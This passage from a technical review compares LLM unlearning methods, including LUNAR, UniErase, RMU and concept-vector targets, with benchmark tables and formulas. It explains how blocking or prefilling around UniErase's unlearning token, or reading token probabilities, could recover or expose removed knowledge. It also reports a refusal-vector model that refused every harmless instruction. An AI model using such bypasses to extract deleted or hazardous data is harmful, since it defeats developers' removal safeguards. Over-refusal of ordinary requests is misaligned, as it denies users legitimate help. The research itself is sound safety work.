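| Llama2-7B | 34.1 | 22.8 (DPO) | 58.6 | 7.8 |
| Gemma-7B | 26.1 | 23.4 (DPO) | 38.3 | 6.3 |
| Qwen2-7B | 33.0 | 24.6 (DPO) | 60.4 | 5.9 |
| Llama3-8B | 38.3 | 21.6 (DPO) | 62.3 | 7.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.0 | 29.1 (NPO) | 59.8 | 15.3 |

(The RMU score for Qwen2.5-7B follows from the ROUGE values in the paper, which prints 69.1, apparently by swapping it with a TOFU result.)

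LUNAR did best on every model by a wide margin. The paper's claim of a 2.9 to 11.7 times improvement covers only the first three models, and the upper figure compares LUNAR with the weakest method. On Qwen2.5-7B, the nearest competitor's score was 1.9 times LUNAR's, where lower scores are better.

The advantage was smaller on TOFU, where LUNAR scored between 13.1 and 21.1. On Llama2-7B it nearly tied with DPO, at 14.9 against 15.2. The scoring method partly explains the smaller advantage. When a user asks what kind of books the invented author Jaime Vasquez writes, LUNAR's model apologises and says it has no access to his personal information or literary works. The apology repeats words from the question that also appear in the true answer, and ROUGE counts these as remembered.

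A bad choice of settings doesn't fully explain RMU's poor results. Its Deviation Score of 58.6 on Llama2-7B matches a run with $c=800$ and $\alpha=1600$, which kept retain ROUGE-1 above 0.8. The developers tried 25 combinations, and the lowest Deviation Score works out at about 40, still five times LUNAR's. But they tested only RMU's default early layers. LUNAR works at a later layer and trains fewer matrices, so its redirection target alone may not explain the gap.

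The LUNAR paper also reports results for facts that models learned in pretraining, such as who wrote *Romeo and Juliet*. Forget ROUGE-1 fell to zero on all five models with either kind of reference prompt. Retain ROUGE-1 was at least 0.97 on four of them and 0.859 on Gemma-7B. On five general tests of reasoning and science, Llama2-7B's accuracy changed by at most one percentage point after unlearning.

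Removing a second PISTOL contract from the same model with LUNAR usually reduced performance on the data the model was meant to retain. Forget ROUGE-1 on the second contract stayed below 0.1, but retain ROUGE-1 was lower than after the first removal on four of the five models, falling from 0.943 to 0.777 on Qwen2-7B and from 1.000 to 0.823 on Gemma-7B. The paper describes this as comparable to a single round. The other methods often did much worse (gradient ascent left Llama2-7B with a retain score of 0.145), but two removals don't show how LUNAR would perform after twenty, which a company receiving weekly deletion requests would need to know.

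### Controllability

LUNAR's developers argue that researchers should also judge unlearning by *controllability*, the model's ability to express its lack of knowledge faithfully, coherently and in a way that fits the question. When asked for the date of the removed contract, the DPO model replied that it wasn't sure what the user was asking. This reply is a kind of refusal, but it wrongly suggests that the question was unclear. The LUNAR model's refusal named the two companies and identified the date as the missing information, much like the reply of the original chat model, which had never seen the contract.

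The paper measures controllability with a *control score*, the cosine similarity between the embeddings of a model's replies and those of suitable refusals. On PISTOL with Llama2-7B, LUNAR scored 0.677, against 0.524 for DPO, 0.352 for NPO and 0.351 for RMU. NPO and RMU score almost the same, although NPO typically gives fluent false answers and RMU gives gibberish, so the score evidently can't distinguish these failures. It also favours LUNAR, which chooses its layer by almost the same measure. On Gemma-7B, DPO scored 0.692 without that advantage, close to LUNAR's 0.701.

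A test in *Unlearners Can Lie* gives more direct evidence that the target affects whether a model declines. After RMU, a model declined only 1.4% of open-ended biosecurity questions. The researchers then trained it further with RMU's forget loss, but replaced the random direction with a refusal vector and updated down-projections at layers 18 and 25. After this, the model declined 61% of the questions when first asked, and 45% both then and when asked again. Ordinary fine-tuning on "I don't know" replies reached 63% when first asked, but only 26% both times. The random target clearly doesn't produce refusals by itself, though the change of layer may also have contributed to the increase.

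### Should the model decline or guess?

Suppose a developer has removed the contract between Wnzatj SAS and Jzrcws SA, and a user asks for its effective date. LUNAR's model declines to answer. A model retrained on the other 19 contracts most likely invents a date, since its forget-set replies have a control score of 0.355, about the same as NPO's. By the usual definition of unlearning, the invented date is correct and LUNAR's refusal is a mistake. But LUNAR gets the better Deviation Score, 7.8 against 34.1 for the retrained model, where lower is better.

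TOFU's retrained model behaves the same way. In *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) asked a retrained model about the parents of Hsiao Yun-Hwa, an invented author whose father is a civil engineer and whose mother is unemployed. The model answered that the father was a makeup artist and the mother a research scientist. GPT-4o classified 74% of this model's answers about the forgotten authors as hallucinations.

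The main argument for imitating the retrained model is that if someone has a right to have their data removed, the result should be the same as if the developer had never used it, whatever that model would reply. This standard also doesn't depend on which refusals someone prefers. In *TULIP*, Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026) scored methods by how closely they matched a retrained model, using the same statistical test as TOFU. LUNAR's forget quality on PISTOL was only 0.08 for both Llama2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, although it preserved the retained knowledge better than any other method they tested. RMU scored higher on Qwen2.5-7B, at 0.20. A value of 0.08 just passes the usual threshold of 0.05, but with only 20 forgotten questions the test can easily miss a difference from the retrained model.

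Au, Kurmanji and colleagues (2026) found in *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* that unusual refusals, including LUNAR's, can reveal what a developer removed even when the answers stay hidden. If a model answers questions about every company except one, for example, its refusals show that someone wanted that company forgotten. For a patient who asked a hospital to delete a record, the record's existence may be the sensitive part.

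But methods that don't aim for a refusal leave traces too. In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, Chen, Pal and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to distinguish models unlearned with RMU or NPO from the originals. The classifiers could exceed 90% accuracy even on prompts unrelated to the forgotten subject, though they did better with internal activations than with text alone. Detecting that a model has undergone unlearning reveals less than a refusal about a named person does. A model that perfectly imitated the retrained model would show neither trace, but current methods don't produce one.

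One argument for declining is that users can't tell an invented date from a real one. *Unlearners Can Lie* counts made-up substitutes for forgotten facts as dishonest, along with refusals that the model abandons when asked again. Invented details may also harm the person whose data the developer deleted. Yuan and colleagues point out that others may believe and spread the false details, so the person might have to disclose the true ones to correct them. They also object that nobody can predict how a retrained version of a large commercial model would behave, so developers have no definite target to imitate.

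LUNAR adds that a good chat model doesn't naturally hallucinate when asked about something it has never seen. A follow-up by the same group, *SEAT* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), supports this. It started with Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B chat models that could acknowledge ignorance, then fine-tuned all their weights on PISTOL, TOFU or recent news. Afterwards, neither model admitted ignorance on any of the test questions about invented things. So the retrained model in these benchmarks probably guesses because it was fine-tuned on confident answers. If a developer removed one contract from a modern assistant's pretraining data and then gave the model the usual safety training, it might well decline to answer questions about that contract.

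That makes declining the better default, at least for assistants that readily admit ignorance. If such a model also declines questions about companies it has never heard of, a refusal about the forgotten company doesn't stand out, and the two standards largely agree. They conflict when a model usually guesses, because refusing is still more honest but reveals which subject was forgotten. For private records, the developer would therefore also need to restore the model's general ability to admit ignorance.

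However, a model that declines to answer hasn't necessarily forgotten the information. *Unlearners Can Lie* reports that models fine-tuned to say "I don't know" still answered many multiple-choice questions on the same subject correctly. *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (2026), which studies models that handle images as well as text, likewise warns that a refusal can conceal intact knowledge. A model that still has the knowledge would be wrong to say "I don't know this", though "I can't provide this" may be true. LUNAR's developers also tested whether attackers could recover the answers, with mostly reassuring results, but those tests don't address how the model should reply.

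### A model that can't refuse

LUNAR depends on the model's existing ability to decline questions it can't answer. The layers after the edited one keep their original weights, so they must already turn activations in the inability state into a sensible refusal. A raw pretrained model, which has learned only to continue text, may not be able to do this. If it answers questions about an imaginary sport by inventing the rules, moving the forget set's activations to the average for such questions would replace true answers with false ones. The LUNAR paper acknowledges this dependence as a limitation.

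Fine-tuning can also make a chat model stop admitting ignorance, which helps explain why the choice of reference prompts matters. For facts learned in pretraining, harmful requests and questions about invented things worked about equally well as reference prompts. For facts added by fine-tuning, LUNAR's developers found that harmful requests worked better, presumably because the model still refused them after it had stopped admitting ignorance.

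Shen and colleagues' SEAT method can preserve that ability. It freezes most of the weights during fine-tuning and trains the model to respond as the original did to questions in which a made-up name replaces the real one. Human judges found that Llama3-8B, after learning the PISTOL contracts this way, still acknowledged its ignorance on 95% of the test questions. A developer who expects deletion requests could use such fine-tuning from the start, although Shen and colleagues did not test LUNAR on the resulting models.

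## UniErase: a dedicated token that leads to "I don't know"

LUNAR relies on a way of declining that the model has already learned. UniErase instead adds a token to the vocabulary and trains it so that whatever follows it is a statement of not knowing. This *unlearning token*, written [UNL], is useful only if it appears at the right moment. UniErase therefore also edits the weights, so that the model begins its reply with [UNL] whenever a question concerns the forget set. Yu and colleagues describe the result as a chain, which for a question $q$ is

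$$q\;\Rightarrow\;[\text{UNL}]\;\Rightarrow\;\text{a statement of not knowing}$$

The chain works because a language model generates each token from all the tokens before it, so the first token of a reply can change everything after it. Yu and colleagues took the idea from safety research, where an affirmative or negative opening strongly affects whether a model answers a harmful request.

### From a soft prompt to a token the model writes itself

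UniErase is closely related to the *soft prompt*, a series of trained vectors that a program places before the embeddings of the user's text. These vectors need not match the embedding of any real word. *Soft Prompting for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Bhaila, Van and Wu, 2024) used soft prompts of 10 to 50 vectors for unlearning, without changing the model's weights.

Their loss has three terms. The first trains the vectors to make the model answer forget-set examples with a label such as "unknown" or "neutral", which is never a correct answer in the task. The other two apply to the retain set. One rewards the right answer, and the other penalises any difference from what the model would have predicted without the soft prompt.

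Bhaila and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on film reviews until it classified almost all of them correctly as positive or negative. The forget set consisted of reviews that mention certain people. With the soft prompt, accuracy on these reviews fell from 99.7% to 13.0%, while accuracy on the other training reviews fell only from 99.9% to 99.2%. On longer reviews from Yelp, the model still classified 55.0% of the forget set correctly, and accuracy on the retain set dropped by almost ten points. On biosecurity questions from WMDP, accuracy fell from 98.1% to 5.4%, far below the 25% expected from guessing. It fell that low because the soft prompt trains the model to give a label that isn't among the four options, so the score isn't evidence of especially thorough forgetting.

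A soft prompt of this kind precedes every query, so the vectors themselves have to separate forget-set questions from the rest. As with run-time steering, anyone who has the weights can leave the vectors out.

UniErase also starts with what is in effect a soft prompt, the single token [UNL], but places it after the question instead of before it. The weight edit then makes the model generate [UNL] itself, so no program has to add it. The edit also determines which questions lead to [UNL], so that selection doesn't have to depend on the token.

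### Training the token

Adding [UNL] to the vocabulary requires two new vectors. A row $e_u$ in the embedding matrix enters the residual stream when [UNL] appears in the text, and a row $\hat e_u$ in the unembedding matrix gives [UNL] a logit, so that the model can predict it. Each row has 4,096 entries in Llama-3.1-8B, so this step trains 8,192 parameters and keeps the model's other eight billion frozen.

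In its basic form, the training objective is

$$\min_{e_u,\,\hat e_u}\;\mathbb{E}_{q,\,a^*}\Big[-\log \pi\big(a^*\mid q\oplus[\text{UNL}]\big)\Big]$$

Here $q$ is a question from the forget set, $\oplus$ joins two pieces of text, and $a^*$ is a random choice from a list of statements such as "I'm not familiar with that subject." The loss falls as the model $\pi$ becomes more likely to produce such a statement after the question and [UNL]. Without [UNL], the model still answers the question correctly, so this step removes no knowledge.

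Yu and colleagues train the token for five epochs on the plain questions, then for three more on a mixture that includes the same questions in the chat format. The last two epochs prepare it for the weight edit. The token learns to work with the original down-projections $W$, and the edit is about to change some of them, so it might stop working. To prevent this, Yu and colleagues continue the training with disturbed weights:

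$$W\leftarrow W+\alpha f(W)$$

The function $f$ draws random noise on the scale of the weights, and $\alpha$ sets its strength. A token that still leads to a statement of not knowing under this noise should also do so after a moderate edit to the weights. The noise is random rather than chosen to do the most harm, although the paper calls it adversarial. The paper also gives the noise a mean equal to the average absolute weight and a variance of zero, which would add the same constant to every entry, so the two values are presumably swapped.

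### Making the question lead to the token

The second step borrows from fact editing, which changes a stored fact by altering a down-projection. An editor can replace "Paris" with another city as the answer to a question, but no ordinary word means that the model has forgotten the answer. [UNL] has that meaning, so the editor can insert it as the new answer.

The edit treats the MLP block as mapping a *key* $k$, the vector that enters $W$, to a *value* $v=Wk$, the block's output. For a question about Carmen Montenegro, the relevant key is the input to $W$ at the last token of her name. Yu and colleagues average this key over several random openings of 2 to 10 tokens, so that it depends less on the surrounding words.

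They then find a new value $v^*$ by substituting a trial vector for the block's output at the end of the name and adjusting that vector by gradient descent until [UNL] becomes a very likely first token of the reply. A penalty on changes to the model's predictions for retain-set questions limits side effects. Each fact therefore gets its own value, whereas LUNAR uses a single displacement.

Let $K_f$ hold the forget-set keys as columns and $V_f$ their new values, and let $K_r$ and $V_r$ hold the keys and existing values to preserve. The edit $\Delta$ should minimise

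$$\lVert (W+\Delta)K_f-V_f\rVert^2+\lVert (W+\Delta)K_r-V_r\rVert^2$$

This is a least-squares problem like LUNAR's. Since the existing weights already map the retained keys to their values ($WK_r=V_r$), the solution, if the inverse below exists, is

$$\Delta=(V_f-WK_f)\,K_f^\top\,\big(K_fK_f^\top+K_rK_r^\top\big)^{-1}$$

The first factor is the change that each forget-set output still needs. The inverse makes the edit small in directions that many retained keys share. The formula gives the edit directly, without repeated passes through the data, although finding each $v^*$ still takes gradient descent. Extra retained keys add little computation, so Yu and colleagues also include a sample of general knowledge much larger than the forget set.

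### The null-space projection

This solution is a compromise, and a large forget set can pull the retained outputs away from their old values. For their experiments, Yu and colleagues therefore use a version based on Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, who restrict the edit to directions that the retained keys don't use. These directions form the *null space*. If $P$ is the matrix that projects onto it, then $PK_r=0$, and any edit of the form $\Delta P$ leaves the retained outputs unchanged:

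$$(W+\Delta P)K_r=WK_r=V_r$$

The retain term is now unnecessary. What remains is to minimise $\lVert (W+\Delta P)K_f-V_f\rVert^2+\lVert\Delta P\rVert^2$, where the second term keeps the edit small. The solution is

$$\Delta P=(V_f-WK_f)\,K_f^\top P\,\big(K_fK_f^\top P+I\big)^{-1}$$

(Yu and colleagues' derivation assumes that $PP^\top$ has an inverse, which isn't true of a projection that removes anything, but their final formula is correct.)

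Suppose keys have two coordinates, the output is a single number and $W=(1,1)$. The retained key is $(1,1)$, with output 2, and the forget key is $(1,0)$, with output 1. The edit should raise the forget output to 3. The only direction perpendicular to the retained key is $(1,-1)$, so

$$P=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&-0.5\\-0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

This sends the retained key to $(0,0)$ and the forget key to $(0.5,-0.5)$. Adding $(2,-2)$ to the weights gives $(3,-1)$. The forget output is now 3, as intended, and the retained output is $3-1=2$, as before. The penalty on the size of the edit would shrink the edit to a third of $(2,-2)$, because the forget key is so short here, but the retained output would still be exactly 2.

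With a second retained key in another direction, such as $(1,0.9)$, no direction would be perpendicular to both. The null space would contain only zero, so an exact projection would reduce every edit to zero. Fang and colleagues represent the knowledge to preserve by keys from 100,000 Wikipedia facts, while a key in Llama-3.1-8B has only 14,336 entries, so in a real model there may also be no direction perpendicular to all the retained keys.

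They solve this by also including directions that the retained keys barely use. They compute the eigenvectors of $K_rK_r^\top$ and keep those with eigenvalues below 0.01. For the keys $(1,1)$ and $(1,0.9)$, the smaller eigenvalue is about 0.003, so the rule treats its direction as free. Raising the forget output by 2 along this direction changes the two retained outputs by about 0.1 each. In practice, the guarantee that retained outputs stay the same therefore holds only approximately, even for the facts in the sample.

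It is also weaker for facts outside the sample. After 2,000 ordinary fact edits to Llama 3 8B with Fang and colleagues' method, the score for leaving neighbouring facts alone had fallen from 89.5 to 67.9. With MEMIT, an editing method that doesn't use the projection, it fell to 51.6, so the projection reduces the damage a good deal but doesn't prevent it.

The choice of key also makes it hard to remove one fact about a person and keep the others. Because a transformer's vectors depend only on earlier words, the key at the end of "Carmen Montenegro" is the same whether the question goes on to ask about her genre or her birthplace. Including her key among the retained keys would make the projection block the edit, but leaving it out means that only the penalty used in finding $v^*$ protects her other facts. This conflict doesn't arise when the request covers everything about a person, as in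 TOFU's standard forget sets.

Yu and colleagues spread the edit over the down-projection matrices in layers 4 to 8. Those five matrices contain about 294 million weights, or 3.66% of the model. The layers are close to the ones RMU trains in Zephyr-7B and much earlier than those LUNAR selects.

### Results on invented authors

The main test removes 400 TOFU entries, a tenth of the benchmark, from Llama-3.1-8B at once. *Forget efficacy* averages six measures of the replies about the forgotten authors, including ROUGE, the probability of the true answer and whether the reply implies that answer. The *retain average* combines scores on the retained authors and real-world facts with accuracy on four general tests. Higher is better for both.

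| Method | Forget efficacy | Retained authors | MMLU | GSM8K (school maths) | Retain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 10.95 | 86.34 | 62.75 | 69.37 | 72.25 |
| DPO+GD | 79.31 | 0.00 | 31.34 | 0.00 | 14.25 |
| ME+GD | 78.01 | 41.92 | 27.85 | 38.59 | 40.83 |
| IDK+AP | 58.42 | 78.03 | 62.18 | 59.14 | 67.22 |
| UniErase | 79.43 | 82.32 | 61.89 | 71.57 | 71.33 |

GD is ordinary training on the retain set. ME pushes the model's predictions on the forget set towards equal probability for every token. IDK+AP combines "I don't know" training with a term that keeps the original answers more likely than refusals on the retain set.

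UniErase forgets only slightly better than DPO+GD, but it keeps nearly everything else. When asked how much money Ali has if he starts with $21 and receives half of Leila's $100, the DPO+GD model replied that it wasn't familiar with the subject, as it did for every question in GSM8K. The UniErase model answered correctly, with $71, and gave no such replies on any of the four general tests. Its replies also stayed as short as the original model's. On MMLU they averaged 8.7 tokens, while the NPO models generated about 500, nearly the maximum allowed.

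Yu and colleagues report a 4.01 times improvement in model ability over DPO+GD, but 4.01 is the relative increase from 14.25 to 71.33, and the ratio is about 5. Both figures mostly reflect the collapse of DPO+GD. IDK+AP is a more useful comparison, and UniErase scores 21 points higher than it on forgetting and 4 points higher on retention. UniErase's two overall scores average 75.38, as the results table shows, but the paper's text gives 78.38.

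Two features of the test favour UniErase. Yu and colleagues trained all the baselines with one learning rate and equal weights on forgetting and retention, although such methods are sensitive to these settings. Only UniErase had the large sample of general knowledge to preserve, which probably helped it on the general tests. The baselines could not easily have used such a sample, because each training step on it would require far more computation for them.

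The experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model is not a reliable check on the baselines. Their scores on the general tests are nearly all identical to those for the 8-billion-parameter model, down to the average reply length, so one set was probably copied by mistake. UniErase's scores differ between the two models. Its forget efficacy reached 86.44 on the smaller model, but maths accuracy fell from 68.54% to 60.00%, a larger loss than any on the 8-billion-parameter model.

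### Real people, repeated requests and single facts

Results on real people are more mixed. RETURN is a benchmark of questions about people with Wikipedia pages. Yu and colleagues used it to test the removal of 400 question-answer pairs from the ordinary Llama-3.1-8B chat model. UniErase scored 85.60 on forget efficacy, against 47.67 for IDK+AP. When asked for Eric Clapton's most recent studio album as of 2018, the UniErase model replied that it wasn't acquainted with the area, while the IDK+AP model named an album from 2016.

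However, UniErase's score on the RETURN facts it should have kept fell from 63.47 to 46.41, while IDK+AP scored 57.56. The overall retain average fell less, from 70.17 to 66.41, because four of its five parts are general tests on which UniErase lost at most about one point. That is slightly below IDK+AP's 67.10. The 100,000 Wikipedia facts or a similar sample can evidently protect broad abilities without fully protecting facts close to the forget set. A developer removing one musician's details would want to check whether the model still answers questions about other musicians correctly.

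To test repeated requests, Yu and colleagues removed TOFU entries in ten rounds of 40, and then in nine rounds of 400, which together covered 90% of the benchmark. In the smaller rounds, the average of forgetting and retention stayed around 75 for UniErase and around 55 for the baselines that kept most of the model's abilities. Other baselines forgot slightly more than UniErase in each round, but their retain averages fell to about 25 or to zero. Over the larger rounds, UniErase also had the highest and steadiest accuracy on general tests. These results are stronger evidence on repeated deletion than LUNAR's two rounds, although the data are still invented profiles in a uniform format.

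UniErase is also fast at removing a single fact. In a test that removed one TOFU entry at a time, it took about 12 seconds, compared with 165 seconds or more for the baselines. One entry is too little data to train a token, so Yu and colleagues add other data for that step. They suggest that a token trained on one forget set might work for another, which would save more time, but leave this for future work.

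### No direct comparison with RMU or LUNAR

Yu and colleagues discuss RMU and LUNAR but include neither among their eight baselines. Two later papers don't compare UniErase with them either. *Unlearning by Extrapolating a Shrink-and-Heal Lookahead* (2026) uses eleven baselines on TOFU, including RMU but not UniErase or LUNAR. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026), whose method combines erasing knowledge with refusing to answer, also includes RMU but omits the other two.

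Comparing scores from separate papers is unreliable. *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) also reports results for removing a tenth of TOFU from Llama-3.1-8B. IDK+AP has a forget efficacy of 65.79 there and 58.42 in Yu and colleagues' table. For DPO with a different retain loss, the figures are 63.58 and 79.02. These gaps between two runs of the same method are larger than many of the differences between methods.

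RMU's results on Llama-3.1-8B suggest where a comparison with UniErase would matter. In *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025), RMU cut the share of direct questions that revealed forgotten TOFU information from 98.25% to 4.00%, with almost no loss on the retained data. That is far better than its results on individual facts in the LUNAR paper. But the plausibility score of its replies fell from 0.1227 to 0.0001, and leakage from indirect questions fell only from 15.60% to 14.55%. UniErase would probably give more sensible replies to direct questions. Indirect questions would be a harder test because its keys come from the subject's name, which those questions may not mention.

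### Other uses of a dedicated token

Several other methods also tie a behaviour to a special token, and they differ mainly in who or what supplies it. *Answer When Needed, Forget When Not* (2024) also uses the term "unlearning tokens". The user or operator places them around a word in the prompt, such as "Paris", and a fine-tuned model answers as if it didn't know that word. This lets the operator change what to forget with each query, but the model has to keep the knowledge available for other queries.

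*I Don't Know* (2024) trains a model to predict a new token where it would otherwise make a mistake. This training updates all the weights along with the token, and the token's probability is supposed to reflect the model's uncertainty. [UNL] does not reflect uncertainty, because the edit attaches it to questions that the model could answer.

*Refusal Tokens* (2024) puts a token at the start of every training reply to mark it as a refusal or an answer. An operator can then change how often the model refuses without retraining it. For example, requiring the refusal token to have a probability of at least 0.8 before the model refuses would reduce refusals. The researchers warn that the token doesn't guarantee a refusal, so they also check the text of the replies. In principle, an operator could adjust [UNL] in the same way.

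*Mark, Don't Erase* (Lee, Han and Yun, 2026) uses a special token to permit answers rather than prevent them. It marks hazardous sentences with the token during further pretraining, then trains the model to answer hazardous questions when the token comes before the answer and to refuse them otherwise. The provider never gives the public the token. On Qwen2.5-14B, accuracy on WMDP's biosecurity questions fell from 79.2% to 17.9%, while the average on related and general MMLU subjects fell from 79.7% to 74.2%. With RMU, the two scores were 22.9% and 72.7%.

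When Lee and colleagues asked for written replies instead of multiple-choice answers, their model refused 87.9% of the hazardous questions and the RMU model refused 0.4%. Most of the RMU model's replies were wrong, but 13.8% still contained details that someone could act on, compared with 6.9% for the token method. However, the token method also refused 30.1% of ordinary virology questions. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their method leaves the hazardous knowledge in the model, and they assume that outsiders never obtain the weights.

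### When forgetting depends on one token

UniErase also depends on a single token, but in the opposite direction, since its model has to produce [UNL] to avoid answering. Someone who controls how the model generates text can forbid [UNL] by setting its probability to zero. The model then generates one of the remaining tokens, and the edit doesn't determine which one.

Suppose that after the edit the model gives [UNL] a probability of 95% when asked about Carmen Montenegro's genre. If "Historical" has 4% and all other tokens share 1%, blocking [UNL] raises "Historical" to 80%, which recovers the answer. If "Historical" has only 0.05%, it rises to just 1%. The main term in the search for $v^*$ rewards a high probability for [UNL], so it has the same value in both cases. A test of ordinary replies would also give both models the same score, so an evaluator has to block the token to tell them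 apart.

Someone can also bypass the token by writing the start of the reply for the model. If the reply already begins "Carmen Montenegro writes in the genre of", the position where [UNL] should appear has passed. The edit may still have an effect, because it changes the vector at the end of her name and later tokens can draw on it. But Yu and colleagues optimise for [UNL] directly after the question, so their objective does not ensure that it will appear in the middle of a sentence.

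An ordinary user of a hosted chatbot usually can't block tokens, and many services don't let users write the start of the model's reply either. A company that runs its own chatbot can also make practical use of the token by counting how often it appears, looking for questions that trigger it by mistake and hiding it from the displayed text.

Unusual refusals can already reveal what a developer removed, and the [UNL] token makes the removed content easier to find. Anyone who can see the model's token probabilities could go through a list of names and note which ones make [UNL] likely, even if the model doesn't output it.

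Models that reason before answering pose a different problem, because their first token begins the reasoning and the answer comes much later. *R-TOFU* (2025) compares ways of training such models to say "I don't know". When forgetting 1% of the authors, a flat refusal in the reasoning gave an overall score of 0.4818. Reasoning that led plausibly to uncertainty scored 0.6045, apparently because it gave the model less opportunity to reason its way back to the forgotten fact. A version of UniErase for these models would probably need a token that leads to a line of reasoning, since the short statements Yu and colleagues use resemble the flat refusals that did worst.

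## What the choice of target does to the rest of the model

Li and colleagues concluded that the direction of RMU's target isn't important, but they judged it by WMDP and MMLU, which mostly measure whether a model picks the right multiple-choice answer. Two targets could give the same scores but produce models that differ in how often they refuse, how truthful they are or which language they write in. The choice of target shouldn't matter for any of this if the target is only a place to send unwanted representations, but it could change answers unrelated to the forget set if the later layers respond to it as a meaningful direction.

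Dang and colleagues argue that the target carries meaning. Their *controllable side effect hypothesis* builds on the linear representation hypothesis. If a model represents truthfulness as a direction, training that pushes forget-set representations along that direction should suppress the forbidden knowledge, as a random vector does, and also make the model more truthful.

To find a concept's direction, they train a logistic-regression probe to distinguish two groups of prompts by their layer-7 representations. The probe's weights, scaled to length 1, become the concept vector $w$. They then train the model with the displacement loss given earlier to shift its forget-set representations by $c\,w$, using Wikipedia as the retain text. As a control, they repeat the training with a random vector $u$ in place of $w$.

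The control works only if $u$ doesn't happen to point along the concept. For a vector that is equally likely to point anywhere in $d$ dimensions, they prove that

$$\Pr\big(|u\cdot w|\le\epsilon\big)\;\ge\;1-2\exp\Big(-\frac{(d-1)\,\epsilon^2}{2}\Big)$$

With 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between the two stays within 0.05 of zero at least 98.8% of the time. This doesn't apply to RMU's target, whose entries are all positive. Its cosine with $w$ is about 0.87 times that of the all-ones direction, so it would overlap with any concept whose entries lean towards one sign.

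### What a concept vector changes

Each row below compares an original model with two unlearned versions. All figures are percentages.

| Concept added | Measure | Model | Original | Random vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Correct on TruthfulQA (one right option) | Zephyr-7B | 39.0 | 38.4 | 44.9 |
| | | Mistral-7B | 28.2 | 28.6 | 34.1 |
| Positive sentiment | Negative film reviews labelled negative | Zephyr-7B | 82.5 | 77.1 | 43.9 |
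| | | Mistral-7B | 95.3 | 93.9 | 55.4 |
| Less stereotyping | Stereotyped word chosen to fill a gap | Zephyr-7B | 52.7 | 53.0 | 47.7 |
| | | Mistral-7B | 60.8 | 46.8 | 36.6 |
| Refusal | Harmless instructions refused | Zephyr-7B | 8.6 | 9.6 | 37.5 |
| | | Llama-3-8B | 3.8 | 4.8 | 100.0 |
| Japanese | Replies to English prompts containing Japanese | Zephyr-7B | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Naming capitals | Right capital given without being asked for one | Zephyr-7B | 24.6 | 11.2 | 69.0 |
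| | | Mistral-7B | 11.9 | 7.7 | 70.4 |

All the concept-vector models in the table also forgot most of the hazardous material. Their WMDP accuracy fell from at least 54.4% to between 25.0% and 31.8%, and their MMLU accuracy fell by 1.3 to 6.7 points.

With the refusal vector, Llama-3-8B refused every harmless instruction in the test, so it would be useless as an assistant. Its benchmark scores still looked like a success, with WMDP accuracy falling from 58.7% to 31.8% and MMLU accuracy only from 63.8% to 62.5%. MMLU doesn't detect the refusals because the model never has to write a reply.

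These tests use ordinary prompts, so the shift must also affect text outside the forget set. The retain term protects only text that resembles the retain set, and user instructions differ considerably from Wikipedia articles. LUNAR also steers towards refusal, but its retain examples on PISTOL were questions in the same format as the forget set, and the model still answered most of them. Retain examples written as chat instructions might have prevented much of Llama-3-8B's over-refusal.

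Some of the other results are weaker than they look. On Mistral-7B, stereotyped choices fell by 24.2 points, but the random vector accounts for 14.0 of those. "Positive sentiment" here means mislabelling negative reviews, not adopting a cheerful tone. When Dang and colleagues pushed Mistral-7B towards negative sentiment instead, the random-vector control gave neither label to 93.2% of the positive reviews, so a random vector isn't always harmless. The truth probe classified only about 71% of its validation examples correctly. Half of TruthfulQA's questions were used to make the truth vector, and the multiple-choice version reuses the same questions, which may have inflated the gains.

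In the capitals test, the prompt gives a country's name followed by "Label:" and doesn't mention capitals. The concept vector points from these prompts to ones that say "Capital:", so it stands in for the missing instruction, but only partly, since the original Zephyr-7B scored 91.5% with the real instruction. Vectors for three other tasks (antonyms, past tenses and people's languages) cut Zephyr-7B's score on capitals from 24.6% to between 0.7% and 8.4%, lower than the random vector did, although Dang and colleagues describe unrelated tasks as unaffected.

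In another experiment, a vector replaced five worked examples of school maths. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on GSM8K without examples rose from 10.1% to 47.2%, compared with 81.8% with the real examples. However, WMDP accuracy fell only from 64.4% to 41.6%, and MMLU accuracy dropped by 13 points. On Zephyr-7B, the gain in maths was about one point.

### Reversing a concept

Dang and colleagues also tested what they call ablation, which sets the target at

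$$h^{\text{frozen}}-c\,(h^{\text{frozen}}\cdot w)\,w$$

With $c=1$, this removes the part of the representation along $w$ and leaves the rest unchanged. But the experiments mostly used values of $c$ between 40 and 120. If a representation is $(3,1)$ and $w=(0,1)$, the target is $(3,0)$ for $c=1$ and $(3,-49)$ for $c=50$. So in most of the experiments, the method reverses and greatly exaggerates the concept instead of deleting it.

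The behavioural effects were large. Llama-3-8B's refusals of harmful instructions fell from 98.1% to 1.9%, and Zephyr-7B's TruthfulQA score fell from 39.0% to 26.1%. Forgetting was less thorough than with addition, and MMLU scores usually fell more. With a random vector, this method unlearned almost nothing in most tests. Dang and colleagues attribute this to a random direction being unrelated to any concept. A simpler explanation is that, in 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically captures only about 1/64 of a representation's length, so the target may have been too close to the starting point.

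### A shift or a fixed destination

Dang and colleagues also put the truth vector into RMU's own loss, to separate the effect of a meaningful target from the effect of a displacement. The table gives scores on the version of TruthfulQA with several correct options, with WMDP accuracy in brackets.

| | Zephyr-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 55.0 (54.4) | 42.6 (55.7) |
| Random destination (RMU) | 55.1 (26.5) | 43.7 (26.6) |
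| Truth vector as destination | 56.1 (24.9) | 46.3 (25.5) |
| Random displacement | 55.9 (25.6) | 42.9 (25.5) |
| Truth vector as displacement | 62.3 (28.2) | 49.9 (25.0) |

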